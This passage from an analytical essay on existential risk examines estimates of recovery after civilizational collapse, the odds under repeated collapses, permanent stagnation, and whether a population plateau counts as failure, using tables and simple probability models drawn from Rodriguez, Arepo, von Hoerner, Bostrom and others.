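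Most of the speed-up comes from one guess, that surviving laws, values and institutions would make recovery 5 to 10 times faster. She calls this guess very speculative. The third row of this table shows what happens to her slowest case without it:

| Assumption | Average recovery time | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Industry normally takes 10,000 years, and survivors are 3 times faster | 3,300 years | 99.6% |
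| Industry normally takes 90,000 years, and survivors are 3 times faster | 30,000 years | 97% |
| Industry normally takes 90,000 years, and institutions give no help | 165,000 years | 84% |

The long recovery times also conflict with the reasons for the speed-up. Books last for centuries and steel for perhaps a few thousand years, so neither would help much during a recovery that took 30,000 years.

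More fundamentally, the formula assumes that survivors will always recover if they live long enough, which Hoyle denied. If a society without easy coal can never industrialize, T is infinite and the chance of recovery is zero, however long people survive. Rodriguez's evidence on surface coal, charcoal and scrap addresses Hoyle's argument. Her 97% figure doesn't strengthen the case against him, because it already assumes he is wrong.

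The agreement between these optimistic estimates is also weaker support than it seems, because the researchers looked at much of the same evidence together. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's work, and MacAskill gave her guidance. She also drew heavily on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who published his own chapter on collapse and recovery in 2023.

### Repeated collapse

If civilization keeps collapsing, one of the collapses may be permanent even if recovery from each is very likely. If civilization recovers from each collapse with probability p, the chance that it recovers from n collapses in a row is pⁿ. With p at 0.95, that chance is 60% for ten collapses and only 8% for fifty. On average, civilization would recover 19 times before a collapse became permanent.

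The result depends heavily on whether recovery gets harder or easier. In this table, the first recovery always has a 5% chance of failing:

| Recoveries in a row | Risk of failure stays at 5% | Risk doubles each time | Risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 68% | 91% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% | 91% |
| 10 | 60% | 0% | 90% |

The risk might double with each collapse if every civilization burned the best remaining fuel and scattered more phosphorus. If survivors instead learned to avoid their ancestors' mistakes, for which the radiocarbon survey by Riris and colleagues offers weak evidence, the risk might halve each time. Civilization would then have about a 90% chance of recovering from all its collapses, however many there were.

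Arepo expects the risk to rise, and argues that recovery is the wrong goal anyway. For Arepo, success means settling other stars, and the danger is greatest between the invention of nuclear weapons and that achievement. If the chance of collapse is r in each year and the dangerous period has N years left,

chance of success = (1 − r)ᴺ

With r at 0.3% and 75 years to go, our civilization has an 80% chance of success. A successor would have to survive the whole period, which Arepo puts at 155 years. If scarce resources made progress four times slower, the period would last 620 years and the successor's chance of success would be 16%.

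These inputs are mostly guesses. The 155 years come from a forecasting website's estimate of when people might have a self-sustaining colony on Mars, and Arepo admits that the fourfold slowdown could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The essay also overstates the speed of gradual decline. If progress became 1.4 times slower after each collapse, the ninth civilization would be the first to face a 16-fold slowdown, not the fifth as Arepo writes. Still, the model shows a real gap in the optimistic estimates, which mostly consider a single collapse. Rodriguez agrees that resources might not last through many collapses.

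The risk of permanent collapse also builds up only if civilizations keep collapsing after they recover. Suppose each civilization has a 50% chance of collapsing and otherwise finds a lasting way to avoid it. If p, the chance of recovering from each collapse, is 0.95, the chance that a collapse eventually becomes permanent is about 5%. It rises to 31% if each civilization has a 90% chance of collapsing, and to 100% if every civilization collapses.

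In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four long-run futures: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau, and a "posthuman" condition in which people or their successors gain abilities far beyond ours. He argued that recurrent collapse is unlikely to last forever, because in each cycle civilization might die out or break through to a much more advanced state. Unless the chances of those outcomes shrink quickly from one cycle to the next, one of the two will eventually happen.

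### Stagnation without a crash

Von Hoerner feared permanent stagnation. He thought that competition drives progress, but that much competition is too dangerous on a crowded planet with nuclear weapons. To survive, its people would need a strong world government that valued stability above everything else. He also thought that medicine would weaken natural selection and that people would eventually turn to selective breeding, which might produce a species that was perfectly content and never wanted change.

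Von Hoerner said that this was not a prediction and that he hoped it was wrong, but he thought irreversible stagnation had some chance of happening and saw only a "narrow path" between it and disaster. He suggested radio contact with other civilizations as a way out, since they could compete with one another but not kill one another. He estimated that finding a partner would take 2,000 to 6,000 years, so a society would have to remain stable and curious enough to keep searching.

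For stagnation to be irreversible, though, the chance of escape must be almost exactly zero. If a stagnant society had a 1% chance of changing in each century, it would have a 63% chance of changing within 10,000 years and would almost certainly change within 100,000. Endless stagnation is therefore doubtful for the same reason as endless recovery, which is that a small chance in each century becomes a large one over enough centuries.

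Rodriguez similarly argues that survivors are unlikely to reject technology forever. Every group would have to keep rejecting it for thousands of years, even though any group that changed its mind would gain an advantage. Enforcing a worldwide ban would probably take advanced weapons and surveillance. Permanent stagnation is therefore less likely after a collapse than in a society that never collapsed, which might have the technology to enforce it.

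In *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, Nielsen (2017) imagines a civilization that grows along an S-shaped curve until it reaches the carrying capacity of its galaxy. He also quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who suggested that a society of immortals might avoid risks and develop "a profound commitment to stasis". But Nielsen doubts that a civilization built on science could stay unchanged while it kept making discoveries. If only 1% of today's population wanted to explore the stars, that would be more than 70 million people.

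### Whether a lasting plateau is a failure

Population or energy use can level off without stagnation in von Hoerner's sense. People could go on making discoveries, writing music and changing their laws while their numbers stayed the same. If a growth rate near zero counted as failure, every civilization would fail, because even one that spread through the Galaxy would end up close to such a plateau.

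Some writers judge a plateau by how many more people could have lived without it. In 2002, Bostrom defined existential risk to include anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. By that standard, staying on one planet might be a catastrophe even if everyone there lived well. Arepo similarly thinks the difference between surviving on Earth and settling the stars matters far more than the difference between early extinction and surviving on Earth.

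But even on a plateau, Earth could support an enormous number of people over time. If ten billion people were alive at any time for the next 600 million years, and each lived for 80 years, about 75 quadrillion people would live, roughly 600,000 times as many as have been born so far. Calling this a failure makes sense only if the value of the future rises with the number of people in it, almost without limit. Someone who cares more about how well people live would first want to know whether those people were healthy, free and able to change their society. A plateau under a government like the one in George Orwell's *1984*, which von Hoerner thought quite possible, would be a failure by almost any standard.
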